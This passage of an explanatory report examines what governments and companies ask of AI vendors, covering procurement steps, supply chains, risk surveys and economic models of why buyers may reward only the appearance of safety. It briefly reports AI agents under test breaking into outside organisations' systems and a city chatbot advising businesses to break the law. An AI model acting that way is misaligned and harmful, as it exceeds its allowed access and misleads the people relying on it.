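# What corporate and government buyers ask of AI vendors, and whether it makes AI safer

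## What are AI buyers purchasing, and what counts as an assurance?

In AI procurement, companies and public bodies buy AI systems from outside suppliers instead of building their own. The process covers the decision to buy, the choice of supplier, the contract, and any checks made while the contract runs. Governments get most of their AI this way. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which could not develop AI in-house. Spending varies widely. US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026). Rough Draft Atlanta's *Sandy Springs launches AI assistant* (2026) reports that Sandy Springs, a small city in Georgia, had spent about $56,000 developing a chatbot by June 2026 and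 was to pay its supplier $2,000 a month from August.

The vendor is the company that sells the product. It is often not the developer, the company that trained the underlying AI model, so the buyer has to trust a vendor that is itself trusting the developer. In place of direct knowledge, the vendor offers assurances. An assurance is any statement, document, test result or promise that a vendor gives a buyer as a reason to trust an AI system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* uses the term a little more narrowly, to mean ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems", which leaves out a plain promise to pay if something breaks. Thinks Strategy and Insight's research report *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* notes that British organisations use the same terms to mean different things.

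Vendors spend money producing assurances because buyers ask for them. Buyers may therefore be able to put pressure on the whole industry, independently of regulators and developers' own consciences. Does their demand make AI safer, or only make it look safer?

### One purchase from start to finish

An AI purchase begins with a written statement of what the buyer needs. HigherGov's *Enterprise Generative AI Chatbot Solution*, a database entry for a tender that San José, California, issued in October 2025, says the city's existing tools were fragmented, staff were losing time to repetitive tasks, and the city wanted one secure portal connected to its own data. A careful buyer also asks at this stage whether it needs AI at all. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask*, a checklist for public buyers, includes a question for the IT team about whether rule-based software would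 do the job about as well.

The buyer next issues a request for proposals, or RFP, which sets out what it wants and invites vendors to bid. Cupertino, a neighbour of San José, issued one for a citywide chatbot on 19 November 2025, with bids due on 7 January 2026. The City of Cupertino's *Cupertino Citywide AI Chatbot Solutions and Services Details* (2025) lists the attachments: a questionnaire about features, a service level agreement, the software contract and the insurance requirements. So a bidder can read most of the promises it will have to make before it writes its proposal.

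Vendors answer a procurement questionnaire, a set of written questions, before a contract is signed. Many US cities borrow theirs from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. The coalition's AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, testing and performance. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 300 public bodies use it. California's state government has its own form, the California Department of General Services' *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2024). Bidders first state whether they or any subcontractor will use or offer generative AI, and those that tick "no" skip to the signature.

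Then people score the bids. A procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues her city's process, in which ten employees each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration.

Cities also put purchases through security and legal review. IT staff check how well a product resists data breaches, how easy it is to set up and whether it works with the city's existing software. Some of the seven cities require IT approval before a purchase can go ahead, while others treat the advice as optional. These reviews were developed for conventional software, which reviewers tend to assume does what its programmers intended, and the study found that reviewers seldom check whether an AI system works at all. Three cities had added a separate AI review for this reason. One of them, San José,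 has a written policy that requires an AI review of possible risks and makes the purchasing department responsible for getting vendors to disclose their use of AI.

The contract sets the price, the term and each side's duties, usually starting from a template written by one side's lawyers. It also sets out who pays if something goes wrong. One city employee recalled asking whether the vendor would cover the city if someone sued it for bias. Another city, struggling to reach its vendor, found that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Cities generally had to sign before they could access a system behind the vendor's paywall. Buyers can see a demonstration before signing but often can't run a proper trial, which is a large part of why they rely so heavily on paper assurances.

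When a contract comes up for renewal, buyers should be able to judge the system by their experience with it rather than by documents. San José planned an initial term of two years with five one-year options, which gives it several chances to leave. But in practice cities often did not renegotiate, and some employees regretted their terms only after harms had surfaced. Vendors also added AI features to software already under contract, so a city could acquire an AI system without going through a purchasing process for it.

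A bank buying a customer-service chatbot goes through similar steps, but without the public tender. In a summary of its May 2026 guide to AI procurement, the law firm Lewis Silkin recommends that company buyers check a supplier's finances, the origin of its training data, its security architecture and its AI insurance, then negotiate audit rights and limits on how the supplier uses the buyer's data. The firm warns that the large providers of language models rarely negotiate. Smaller suppliers will, but their standard terms have more gaps.

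Most AI does not go through the full procurement process described above. Johnson and colleagues found that cities more often acquire AI through free subscriptions, donations, card purchases too small to require a tender, or "piggybacking" on another government's contract. Their sample of seven cities is small and skews towards large ones. If the pattern is general, though, a better questionnaire would not apply to most of the AI that public employees use.

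### The chain behind the product

Montgomery County, Maryland, has a chatbot named Monty 2.0 that answers residents' questions on some 3,000 topics. Microsoft's *Montgomery County revolutionizes constituent experiences with an AI chatbot* (2025) gives the seller's side of the story, but it identifies each company's role. A software firm, Zammo.ai, supplied the chatbot, which runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Through that service, Microsoft sells access to models that OpenAI trained. The supply chain therefore runs from OpenAI (developer) to Microsoft (cloud provider) to Zammo.ai (vendor) to the county (buyer).

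OpenAI knows what went into the model and how it was tested before release, but may know very little about a county's rubbish-collection questions. Microsoft runs the computers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that such cloud companies also supply deployment tools and security protocols that shape what others can build. Zammo.ai can see its own software and the analytics on residents' conversations, but it is poorly placed to answer questions about training data. Similar vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not describe data they had never had access to. The county sees its own documents, the chatbot's answers, residents' ratings, and whatever its contract partners choose to pass on.

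Even the model's instructions can come from several organisations, because each one in the chain can add a system prompt, a standing text that tells the model how to behave before any user types anything. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation sees only its own contribution, although the model's answers depend on all of them. The vendor also cannot easily work out from the model's behaviour what produced it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a firm that must explain its system's predictions but cannot probe the underlying model as it could one of its own. The firm has to base its explanation on those given by the companies above it, and these can become less reliable as they pass along the chain.

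Researchers call this limit the "accountability horizon", a term *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) credits to Cobbe and colleagues. A company can see little of its supply chain beyond its contract partners. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the final user. A supplier may know of the risk and keep quiet, probably for commercial confidentiality. It may not know that it has created one. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, and appear only once the system is in use. More disclosure would help with the first. For the other two, there may be no document to disclose, because nobody knows enough to write one.

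Cupertino's tender page lists 22 companies that registered an interest in the city's chatbot contract, and none of them is a well-known model developer. A city in that position asks the vendor its questions, but a developer that isn't bidding has the answers about what the model can do and which safeguards it has.

### What the vendor hands over

An assurance can provide a fact about the system, provide someone's judgement, or shift a cost from one party to another. The main types differ a good deal in which of these they do.

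| Assurance | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answer | The vendor's written reply to a buyer's question before signing | Reports a fact, on the vendor's word |
| Certificate | An outside body's finding that an organisation or product meets a published standard | Passes on a judgement |
| Attestation report | An accountant's or auditor's report on whether a company's own description of its controls holds, as in SOC 2, which deals mainly with data security | Passes on a judgement, with some facts about the tests behind it |
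| Indemnity | A contractual promise to defend the other party against certain claims and pay their cost | Shifts a cost |
| System card | A developer's document on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards | Reports facts, along with the developer's judgement of them |
| Transparency record | A published entry describing an AI system that a public body uses | Reports facts, chiefly to the public |
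| Contract clause | Any other enforceable promise, such as a duty to fix incidents or to allow audits | Shifts a cost if the vendor breaks it; an audit clause can also produce facts later |

This sorting is rougher than a table suggests. One vendor in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The figure is presented as a fact, but its meaning depends on the vendor's judgements about which questions to test and what to count as accurate, which the buyer cannot see. An indemnity, by contrast, contains no information about how the system behaves, but it gives the vendor a financial reason to care.

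A contract clause also shifts nothing unless the buyer enforces it. New York City's MyCity portal, which included a chatbot for business owners, is an example. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city's technology office had paid one contractor $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, project plans and cost estimates. The office could produce no evidence that the contractor had delivered them. It disputed the finding and said it had never expected a final plan. The auditors also concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that the new mayor's administration planned to take it down.

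### Catastrophic risk, cosmetic assurance and safety-washing

The Markup had caught that same chatbot telling businesses to break the law. A shopkeeper who believed it could lose a good deal of money, but the harm would be limited to the people who took the advice. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm to society, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattack or loss of control of AI systems. For example, a model could guide a small group through making a dangerous pathogen. The model that answers questions about shop licences may also have that dangerous knowledge. An ordinary city purchase is therefore relevant to catastrophic risk, because some of the city's money goes, through its suppliers, to the company that decides on the model's safeguards.

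A cosmetic assurance improves the buyer's impression of a system without making the system safer. For example, one completed FactSheet says the vendor's "thoughtful design" ensures that customers can use AI "safely, responsibly, and ethically". This claim may be true, but it is cosmetic because it commits the vendor to nothing and a buyer has no way to test it.

Safety-washing is the broader charge of presenting work or products as contributing to safety when they contribute little or nothing to it. The word, modelled on "greenwashing", was in use by 2022, when Scholl published *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. A research paper with the same main title, *Safetywashing* (2024), compared scores on AI safety benchmarks (standard tests) with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability and with the computing power used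 in training. A developer that had done no safety work could therefore train a more capable model, see its "safety" score rise, and announce progress on safety without lying. *Safety Washing*, a newer paper, applies the term to evaluation methods that systematically overestimate how safe a model is.

Some people object to the term "safety-washing" altogether. A reader of the forum post *Beware safety washing* argued that greenwashing can be measured against a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody agrees on the correct approach to AI safety. The same reader thought it unfair to dismiss work on making models unbiased and not hateful, since a developer that hopes to prevent harm in future should be able to prevent it now. The second point is sound but limited. Stopping a chatbot from insulting residents is real but narrow safety work, and it becomes safety-washing only when the vendor offers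 it as evidence about the risk of pathogens or loss of control.

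## Which AI risks do companies and governments say they worry about?

Buyers can only press vendors about risks they have in mind, and several large surveys have measured which risks concern companies. In *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey, 74% of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment.

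Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review from a Stanford University institute, gives the same two percentages because it uses the same survey, which the AI Index team and McKinsey ran together. It therefore doesn't independently confirm McKinsey's figures. Other results match too, such as the 8% of organisations that reported an AI incident. McKinsey dates this round 2026 and Stanford HAI dates it 2025, so readers could mistake it for two surveys.

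Stanford HAI's version is the more useful of the two because it prints the whole list. Respondents marked which of 15 risks were relevant to their organisation and which their organisation was actively mitigating. The top ten were:

| Risk | Relevant, first round (2024) | Relevant, second round (2025–26) | Actively mitigating, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 61% |
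| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 44% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 57% | 51% | 40% |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | not offered | 44% | 29% |
| Organisational reputation | 45% | 37% | 22% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 23% |
| Resource misuse | not offered | 27% | 18% |

Below these come workforce displacement (16%), environmental impact (14%), national security (12%), physical safety (7%) and political stability (4%).

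The top five risks can all cost the buyer money directly, through a bad decision, a breach, a fine or a lawsuit. Fairness risks, which mostly harm people outside the company, rank ninth.

The exact order deserves little weight, because a different list of risks produces a different order. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025, and asked which AI risks their organisation was "most concerned about". Data privacy and security came first, chosen by 73%. Half chose legal and compliance risks, which included intellectual property. Weak governance tied for third at 46% with a combined option for the quality, consistency and explainability of models, and 30% chose the effect on the workforce. The combined option was the closest to inaccuracy, which was not listed separately. Privacy came first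 here and fourth in the McKinsey ranking, but Deloitte had merged it with security.

A third survey found similar worries. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) describes a survey of 1,500 organisations with revenues of at least $500 million, which Stanford researchers and the consulting firm Accenture ran in January and February 2025. Privacy and data risks led at 65%, followed by reliability (59%), compliance (56%), security (52%) and financial risk (50%). The figure for financial risk was 12% a year earlier, and the rise seems too large to be explained by a change of opinion alone.

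So the surveys agree fairly well on which risks belong near the top, and disagree on which comes first.

### Has the ranking changed since 2023?

McKinsey asked 1,684 people a similar question in April 2023. FM magazine's *Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward* (2023) gives the results as inaccuracy 56%, cybersecurity 53%, intellectual property infringement 46% and regulatory compliance 45%. Cybersecurity and compliance had led in earlier years, but according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2023* (2023), those surveys asked about AI in general, while this one asked about generative AI, which produces text and images. Some of inaccuracy's rise must come from that change.

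The chart in Stanford HAI's full 2025 chapter puts cybersecurity at 66%, compliance at 63% and inaccuracy at 60%, and the 2026 edition repeats those numbers for the earlier round. The web summary, *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), wrongly gives inaccuracy as 64% and cybersecurity as 60%, with compliance also at 63%. A year later Stanford HAI reported that inaccuracy had risen 14 points to 74%, which matches the chart's 60%. A swap of inaccuracy and cybersecurity may explain the summary's 60%, but not its 64%, which appears nowhere on the chart.

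The first round had 759 respondents and the second about 500. If both had been random samples, chance alone could have moved a figure by five or six points between rounds. Inaccuracy's rise from 60% to 74% is well above that range, but cybersecurity's six-point rise and the six-point falls for privacy and intellectual property are borderline. Neither sample was random, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 2023 figure for inaccuracy, 56%, comes from a different survey with a broader mix of respondents, so it should not be treated as part of the same trend.

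Companies may worry more about inaccuracy partly because more of them have now run into it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024) found that 44% of respondents' organisations had suffered at least one negative consequence from generative AI, most often inaccuracy. In the firm's 2025 survey, 51% reported a negative consequence from AI and 30% reported one from inaccuracy, according to CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*.

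Those numbers seem inconsistent with the 8% who reported an AI "incident" in the trust survey, but the difference is probably mostly due to wording. Stanford HAI cites a definition of an incident from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A chatbot quoting the wrong price is a negative consequence, but few people would put it in any of those categories.

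### Naming a risk and acting on it

Companies have long named more risks than they act on. In McKinsey's 2023 survey, 56% called inaccuracy a risk, but only 32% said they were working to mitigate it. By the second round of the trust survey, that gap had nearly closed, with 74% calling inaccuracy a risk and 71% saying they were working to mitigate it.

The gap is wider for other risks. McKinsey calls it especially pronounced for intellectual property and privacy, where it is 11 and 10 points respectively, but Stanford HAI's chart shows a 15-point gap for both reputation and autonomous or unintended actions. Autonomous or unintended actions matter more here because they concern AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions. Only about two-thirds of the organisations that called these actions relevant said they were doing anything about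 them.

Respondents judged for themselves whether they were "actively mitigating" a risk, which could mean anything from having a dedicated testing team to telling staff in a handbook to check the chatbot's work. If some counted minor steps, the real gap is larger than the reported one. However, a company can reasonably decide that a risk is relevant but too small to spend money on, and in that case the gap isn't a failure.

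Companies' stated worries and their behaviour also differ most visibly over agents. In the trust survey, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale. Companies are expanding their use anyway. In a separate McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among Deloitte's respondents, 23% said their companies used agents at least moderately and 74% expected to within two years, while 21% reported a mature model for governing them.

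In the Accenture and Stanford survey, 64% of organisations leaned towards "safety first" when asked to choose between that and "innovate first", yet 58% were exploring agents with minimal supervision. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least a fifth of them leaned towards safety while exploring such agents.

Fortune (2025) covered a Harvard Business Review survey in which only 6% of companies fully trusted agents with core processes, while 72% of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks. A manager can hold both views without hypocrisy and assign someone to check the agent's work. A high percentage for "security and risk concerns" in a survey is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will hold off buying.

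### Could respondents have chosen catastrophic risk?

The surveys mostly did not let companies choose weapons of mass destruction or loss of control as risks. McKinsey's list of 15 includes neither. It does include "cybersecurity", but a company asked about risks to itself will naturally think of its own network. None of Deloitte's five named options is close to either risk. Accenture and Stanford offered 14 risks, 11 of which appear in the published chart. The closest of those is "societal risks", with threats to political stability and national security as the examples.

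Survey respondents can't choose a risk that isn't listed, so its absence from the results is weak evidence that buyers don't care about it. For example, dependence on foreign suppliers is not among the five risks listed in Deloitte's survey. But when Deloitte asked about it separately, 66% of respondents said they were at least moderately concerned about relying on foreign-owned AI, including 22% who were very concerned. Deloitte did not ask directly about engineered pandemics, so we don't know how the same people would have answered.

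A second problem is the wording, because McKinsey asks about risks relevant to the respondent's organisation. A bank's head of AI governance might worry about AI-designed pathogens and still leave the box empty, because her bank's chatbot doesn't pose that risk to the bank. The survey would record the same answer from a colleague who had never thought about it.

McKinsey listed national security in both rounds of its survey, and 11% of respondents called it relevant in the first and 12% in the second. No more than 6% said they were mitigating it, and the same was true of physical safety and political stability. In the Accenture and Stanford survey, the figure for "societal risks" was higher, at 26%, but down from 33% a year before. In Deloitte's survey, the combined share for "other" and "no concerns" rounds to zero, although people seldom choose "other" in surveys. These results suggest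 that people who handle AI risk for a company rarely treat harm to society at large as part of their job. That doesn't show they are indifferent to it, but it matters for procurement because they help decide what the company asks its vendors.

They may also think someone else is responsible for the risks. Organisations in the Accenture and Stanford survey split fairly evenly over whether responsibility for the risks of generative AI lies with the companies that provide the models or with those that use them. A buyer that holds the provider responsible has little reason to list the provider's problems among its own risks, though it might have good reason to ask the provider about them.

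The 44% figure for autonomous or unintended actions is the easiest to overinterpret. McKinsey describes the worry as agents taking unintended actions, misusing tools or operating beyond appropriate guardrails. That covers both an agent that refunds the wrong customer and one that breaks into another company's computers. Because the survey offered a single option for both, the results don't distinguish worry about ordinary malfunctions from worry about early signs of losing control. Most respondents probably had something closer to the refund in mind.

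### What about government buyers?

The evidence on governments is much thinner. Deloitte's sample includes people from government and public services, but its ranking of risks pools them with banks, retailers and manufacturers. Tinkoff and colleagues had 81 respondents from the public and social sector whose organisations used AI. With a group that small, chance can shift a percentage by about 11 points either way, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring risks in the table above.

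In the United States, 80.4% of local policymakers supported stricter data privacy rules, 76.2% supported retraining for the unemployed and 72.5% supported regulating how AI is deployed, according to the public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Only 34.2% backed a ban on facial recognition by law enforcement. These figures reflect officials' views on what the law should be, not what they would require of an AI vendor. The chapter also reports Ipsos polls of the general public, which are even less relevant to procurement because most of the people polled have never bought software for an organization.

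Even so, privacy ranks first among the officials, as it does in two of the three company surveys. This fits with the attention to data breaches that Johnson and colleagues found in city IT reviews. The checks officials make during a purchase are better evidence of their priorities than a poll about legislation.

Governments and state-owned firms may give more weight to where a system comes from. A former executive at a large telecommunications company told Deloitte that state-run companies in particular were sceptical of anything from outside the country. That is one person's impression, but 77% of companies in Deloitte's survey said they considered an AI product's country of origin when choosing a vendor. This is one of the few findings in these surveys that directly concerns the choice of vendor, and it is unrelated to how the system behaves.

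### After the incidents of summer 2026

Tinkoff and colleagues extended their list of risks to include separate lines for AI-driven social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access), AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities, and unauthorised or unintended action. The companies earning most from AI were much more likely than others to be working on technical exploitation and on unauthorised or unintended action. The answers were collected between 4 May and 8 June, before developers disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. The results therefore provide a baseline from before the disclosures but can't show how companies reacted to them.

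A later survey, commissioned by the software company SAS and published on 2 September, covered 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries (Semafor, *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds*, 2026). Nearly 90% said agents played some part in decisions at their organisations. About three-quarters trusted generative AI, and 66% trusted agents. The 66% figure would suggest that the July disclosures did limited damage to trust, but only if people answered after them. The publication date doesn't show whether they did, and with a survey of this size, they could quite possibly have answered earlier.

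The 66% figure for trust in agents is also far higher than the 6% in the Harvard Business Review survey who fully trust agents with core processes. The two figures measure very different things, so a headline about trust in AI means little unless readers know what question was asked.

### Who answers, who pays and what companies spend

None of these surveys specifically targeted procurement staff. McKinsey's trust survey went to people who govern AI or invest in it, and Deloitte's went to senior leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects. Many of them presumably influence purchases, but they were answering for the whole organisation, and governance specialists have some professional interest in their organisation taking risk seriously. McKinsey's trust survey also contains no responses from China.

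Nearly all the sponsors sell something that a worried company might buy. McKinsey, Deloitte and Accenture advise on AI, and at least one of them helped run the trust survey that carries Stanford HAI's name. The conflict of interest is clearest in Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the software company AvePoint commissioned. It reports that 17.6% of organisations could not tell whether staff were using unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3%, and concludes from this that organisations are seeking a "trust layer" for AI. The finding may well be accurate, but sponsors choose the questions, and they are likely to ask about problems they can charge to solve. That could be another reason why the surveys don't list catastrophic risk separately.

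Sponsorship probably distorts the reported size of the problem more than the ranking of risks. McKinsey, for example, has no obvious reason to rank inaccuracy above privacy. But estimates of how well prepared companies are vary widely with who does the grading. Infosys, an IT services firm, surveyed 1,500 executives for *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* and, by its own standard, rated fewer than 2% of companies as leaders in responsible AI. PwC (2025) asked 310 US business leaders to place their own organisations, and 61% chose one of the two most advanced stages.

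Some of the reported trends also rest on very few answers. McKinsey warns that confidence in responding to AI incidents has declined, and Stanford HAI's chart shows the share of organisations rating their response "excellent" falling from 28% to 18%. Only organisations that had had an incident answered that question. They made up 8% of about 500 organisations, or roughly 40, which is too few to support a claim about companies in general.

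McKinsey also goes further than its data in explaining why companies act. It sees a shift from compliance towards business value, because some regulations have lost influence. The share of respondents citing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, fell from 65% to 60%. But the share naming regulatory compliance as a risk stayed at 63%, and the share reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%.

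Spending would be a firmer test of how much companies care than ticking a box. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which presents the first round's results, found that most organisations planned to spend more than $1 million on responsible AI in the coming year, including staff, technical systems and legal advice. In the second round, 41% of companies with revenues of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. For a company that size, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue. McKinsey points out that companies spending at this level are far more likely to report substantial profits from AI, and concludes that such spending helps create value. It could equally be that companies already making money from AI have more to spend on managing it.

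These are also plans, not audited accounts. In the first round, McKinsey reported that around 55% of organisations were investing in reducing inaccuracy, and slightly over half in cybersecurity and compliance. It did not report how much they were spending on each risk, so it is unclear whether companies spend the most on the risks they say worry them most.

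## Why might a buyer reward the appearance of safety?

A company can worry sincerely about inaccuracy or data leaks and still pay for a product that only looks safe. It may be unable to tell how safe the product is, or it may be able to tell but have little reason to want anything better. Economists and sociologists worked out several reasons for this long before companies sold chatbots, by studying used cars, job applicants, schoolteachers and employment law.

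### Quality the buyer can't see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) takes used cars as its main example. Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. A buyer doesn't know, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Many owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale drops, and buyers offer even less.

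In Akerlof's worked example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody will pay 1. The same happens at every other price.

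AI vendors could face a milder version of this. Suppose two of them bid for a city's chatbot contract, and only one has spent heavily on testing. If their proposals read alike, the city has no reason to pay more to the careful vendor, which has higher costs to recover. Unlike a car owner, a vendor can choose how good its product will be, but it has little incentive to make it better. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers by the average, the rewards for good quality go mostly to the whole group, so a vendor that pays for better testing gets only a small part of the benefit.

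Akerlof also describes remedies: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; licences and qualifications; and brand names, which let disappointed customers punish the seller by shopping elsewhere. Brand names work best for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot's tendency to misquote prices, which its seller will soon hear about. Customers might be happy with a model for years without noticing that it could help someone make a pathogen.

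### What a certificate can tell a buyer

Any vendor can claim to be careful, so a buyer may look for something that costs money to obtain. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines when an employer can learn about a worker's ability from a signal that takes money or effort to acquire, such as education. The signal has to be easier for able workers to acquire than for others, and the difference has to be large enough to change who acquires it.

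In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get y* of education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers will if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can sort the workers perfectly, even though education in this model teaches them nothing useful.

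The same reasoning applies to a certificate. In an invented example, a certificate is worth $100,000 in sales to a vendor because buyers turn away vendors without one. A careful vendor pays $40,000 to get it, while a careless vendor pays $60,000 because it has more to tidy up before the audit. Both come out ahead, so both get certified, and buyers can't use the certificate to tell them apart. If a stricter audit raised the careless vendor's cost to $150,000, that vendor would lose $50,000 by getting certified, so only the careful vendor would do it and buyers could tell the two apart. Field evidence is needed to show whether real certificates are strict enough to do this.

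A useless certificate can also last for a long time. Spence showed that workers may all keep acquiring a qualification that conveys no information, because anyone who stopped alone would earn less. A good certificate can become useless if enough buyers demand it. If demand made the strict certificate worth $200,000 in sales, the careless vendor would pay $150,000 to get it too.

In Spence's model, workers can't change how productive they are, but vendors can become more careful, so certificates might improve conduct as well as sort vendors. In the invented example, reforming would save a careless vendor $20,000 on the weak certificate. With the strict certificate, reforming would be worth $60,000, the profit the careful vendor makes from being certified. If reform costs $50,000, only the strict certificate makes it worthwhile.

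It also matters what the vendor is careful about. Spence notes that a signal can be informative for some jobs and not for others, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability but not another. If an audit is easier to pass for companies with good data security, a buyer can learn about a vendor's data security from the result, but may learn very little about whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon.

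A missing certificate doesn't prove that a vendor is careless, either. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge workers directly. In the model, some of the best workers skip the signal and take jobs with the better-informed employers. A good AI vendor might likewise skip certification if it sells mainly to banks that run their own tests.

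### Rewarding the work that shows

Buyers can also change what developers work on, sometimes for the worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the critics when time spent on one task leaves less for the other. They also argue that a bonus for finishing home repairs on time can draw a builder's attention away from details the homeowner can't easily measure. If those details are essential, the best contract in their model has no bonus.

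For an invented AI version, take a developer with a fixed amount of effort to spend on safety. It divides this effort between visible work v, such as the documents and audits that buyers ask for, and hidden work h, such as research on safeguards that no buyer is able to judge. It chooses the split that maximises

a√v + b√h

Here a is the reward for visible work, which comes largely from buyers. The reward for hidden work, b, might come from the law, the developer's long-term interests or its staff's convictions. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task achieves less than the one before. At the best split, one more hour is worth the same on either task, so a/√v = b/√h. Hidden work's share of the total is therefore

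b² / (a² + b²)

With a = 10, hidden work gets about 1% of the effort when b = 1 and 20% when b = 5. The share grows about twentyfold when b grows fivefold because the formula squares both rewards.

The same sensitivity works in the other direction. If buyers become twice as demanding about documents, so that a rises from 10 to 20 while b stays at 5, the hidden share falls from 20% to about 6%. Their extra pressure for safety has reduced the part of it they can't see.

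That result depends heavily on the total being fixed. If the developer could hire unlimited suitable people at a constant wage, it would respond to the buyers by adding visible work without reducing hidden work. So the danger to hidden work is greatest where experienced staff, computing power or managers' attention is scarce.

To get round the problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could have a compliance team deal with buyers so that its researchers don't have to, although the two teams would still compete for money. Buyers can't impose this arrangement because they don't employ the developer's staff, and buyers who go through a vendor often have no contract with the developer.

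### Harm that falls on outsiders

Even if buyers could see exactly how safe every model was, they would still pay too little to prevent a catastrophe, because most of its victims would have had no part in the sale. Economists call a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders an externality.

A single buyer's expected loss from a catastrophe can be far smaller than society's. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Society's expected loss is then $100 million a year. If 100,000 buyers shared the loss equally, each would expect to lose $1,000 a year. A company could spend that much on a few hours of legal advice about the contract.

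Even $1,000 is probably too high, because it is each buyer's share only if buyers bear the whole loss. If nine-tenths of the harm fell on people who hadn't bought the product, each buyer's share would be $100.

Buyers would also struggle to act together. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves the risk, a reduction worth $50 million a year to society. If buyers shared the loss equally, each would gain $500 from the safeguard and need to contribute only $200. But each buyer would be protected if the others paid, whether or not it contributed, and its $200 alone would achieve nothing. Akerlof also found a gap between private and social returns in the markets he studied, but that gap came from buyers' ignorance, so better information could narrow it. Here better information wouldn't help, because each buyer really does have little at stake. Making the vendor liable for the full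 loss would help more, but hardly any vendor could pay $1 trillion.

If a national government counts its citizens' losses as its own, and they would bear a quarter of the harm, the same risk costs it $25 million a year. That could justify demanding safety terms. A small city has far less at stake. Even in a national government, a purchasing officer whose superiors judge her on price and delivery may not act on the national interest.

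Externalities may also be part of the reason why so few organisations in McKinsey's trust survey marked national security as a relevant risk.

### Proof of diligence

Some buyers want paperwork for their own protection. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many rules, departments and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they improve the work. A company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. It commissions economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them to show that they acted prudently. The formal structure can then differ from the daily work with little objection.

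A manager who buys an AI system that later gives illegal advice will have to explain the choice to a board or a regulator. In another invented example, the system has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost the buyer $5 million in penalties and lost business. That is an expected cost of $100,000. The manager can spend $50,000 on either of two things:

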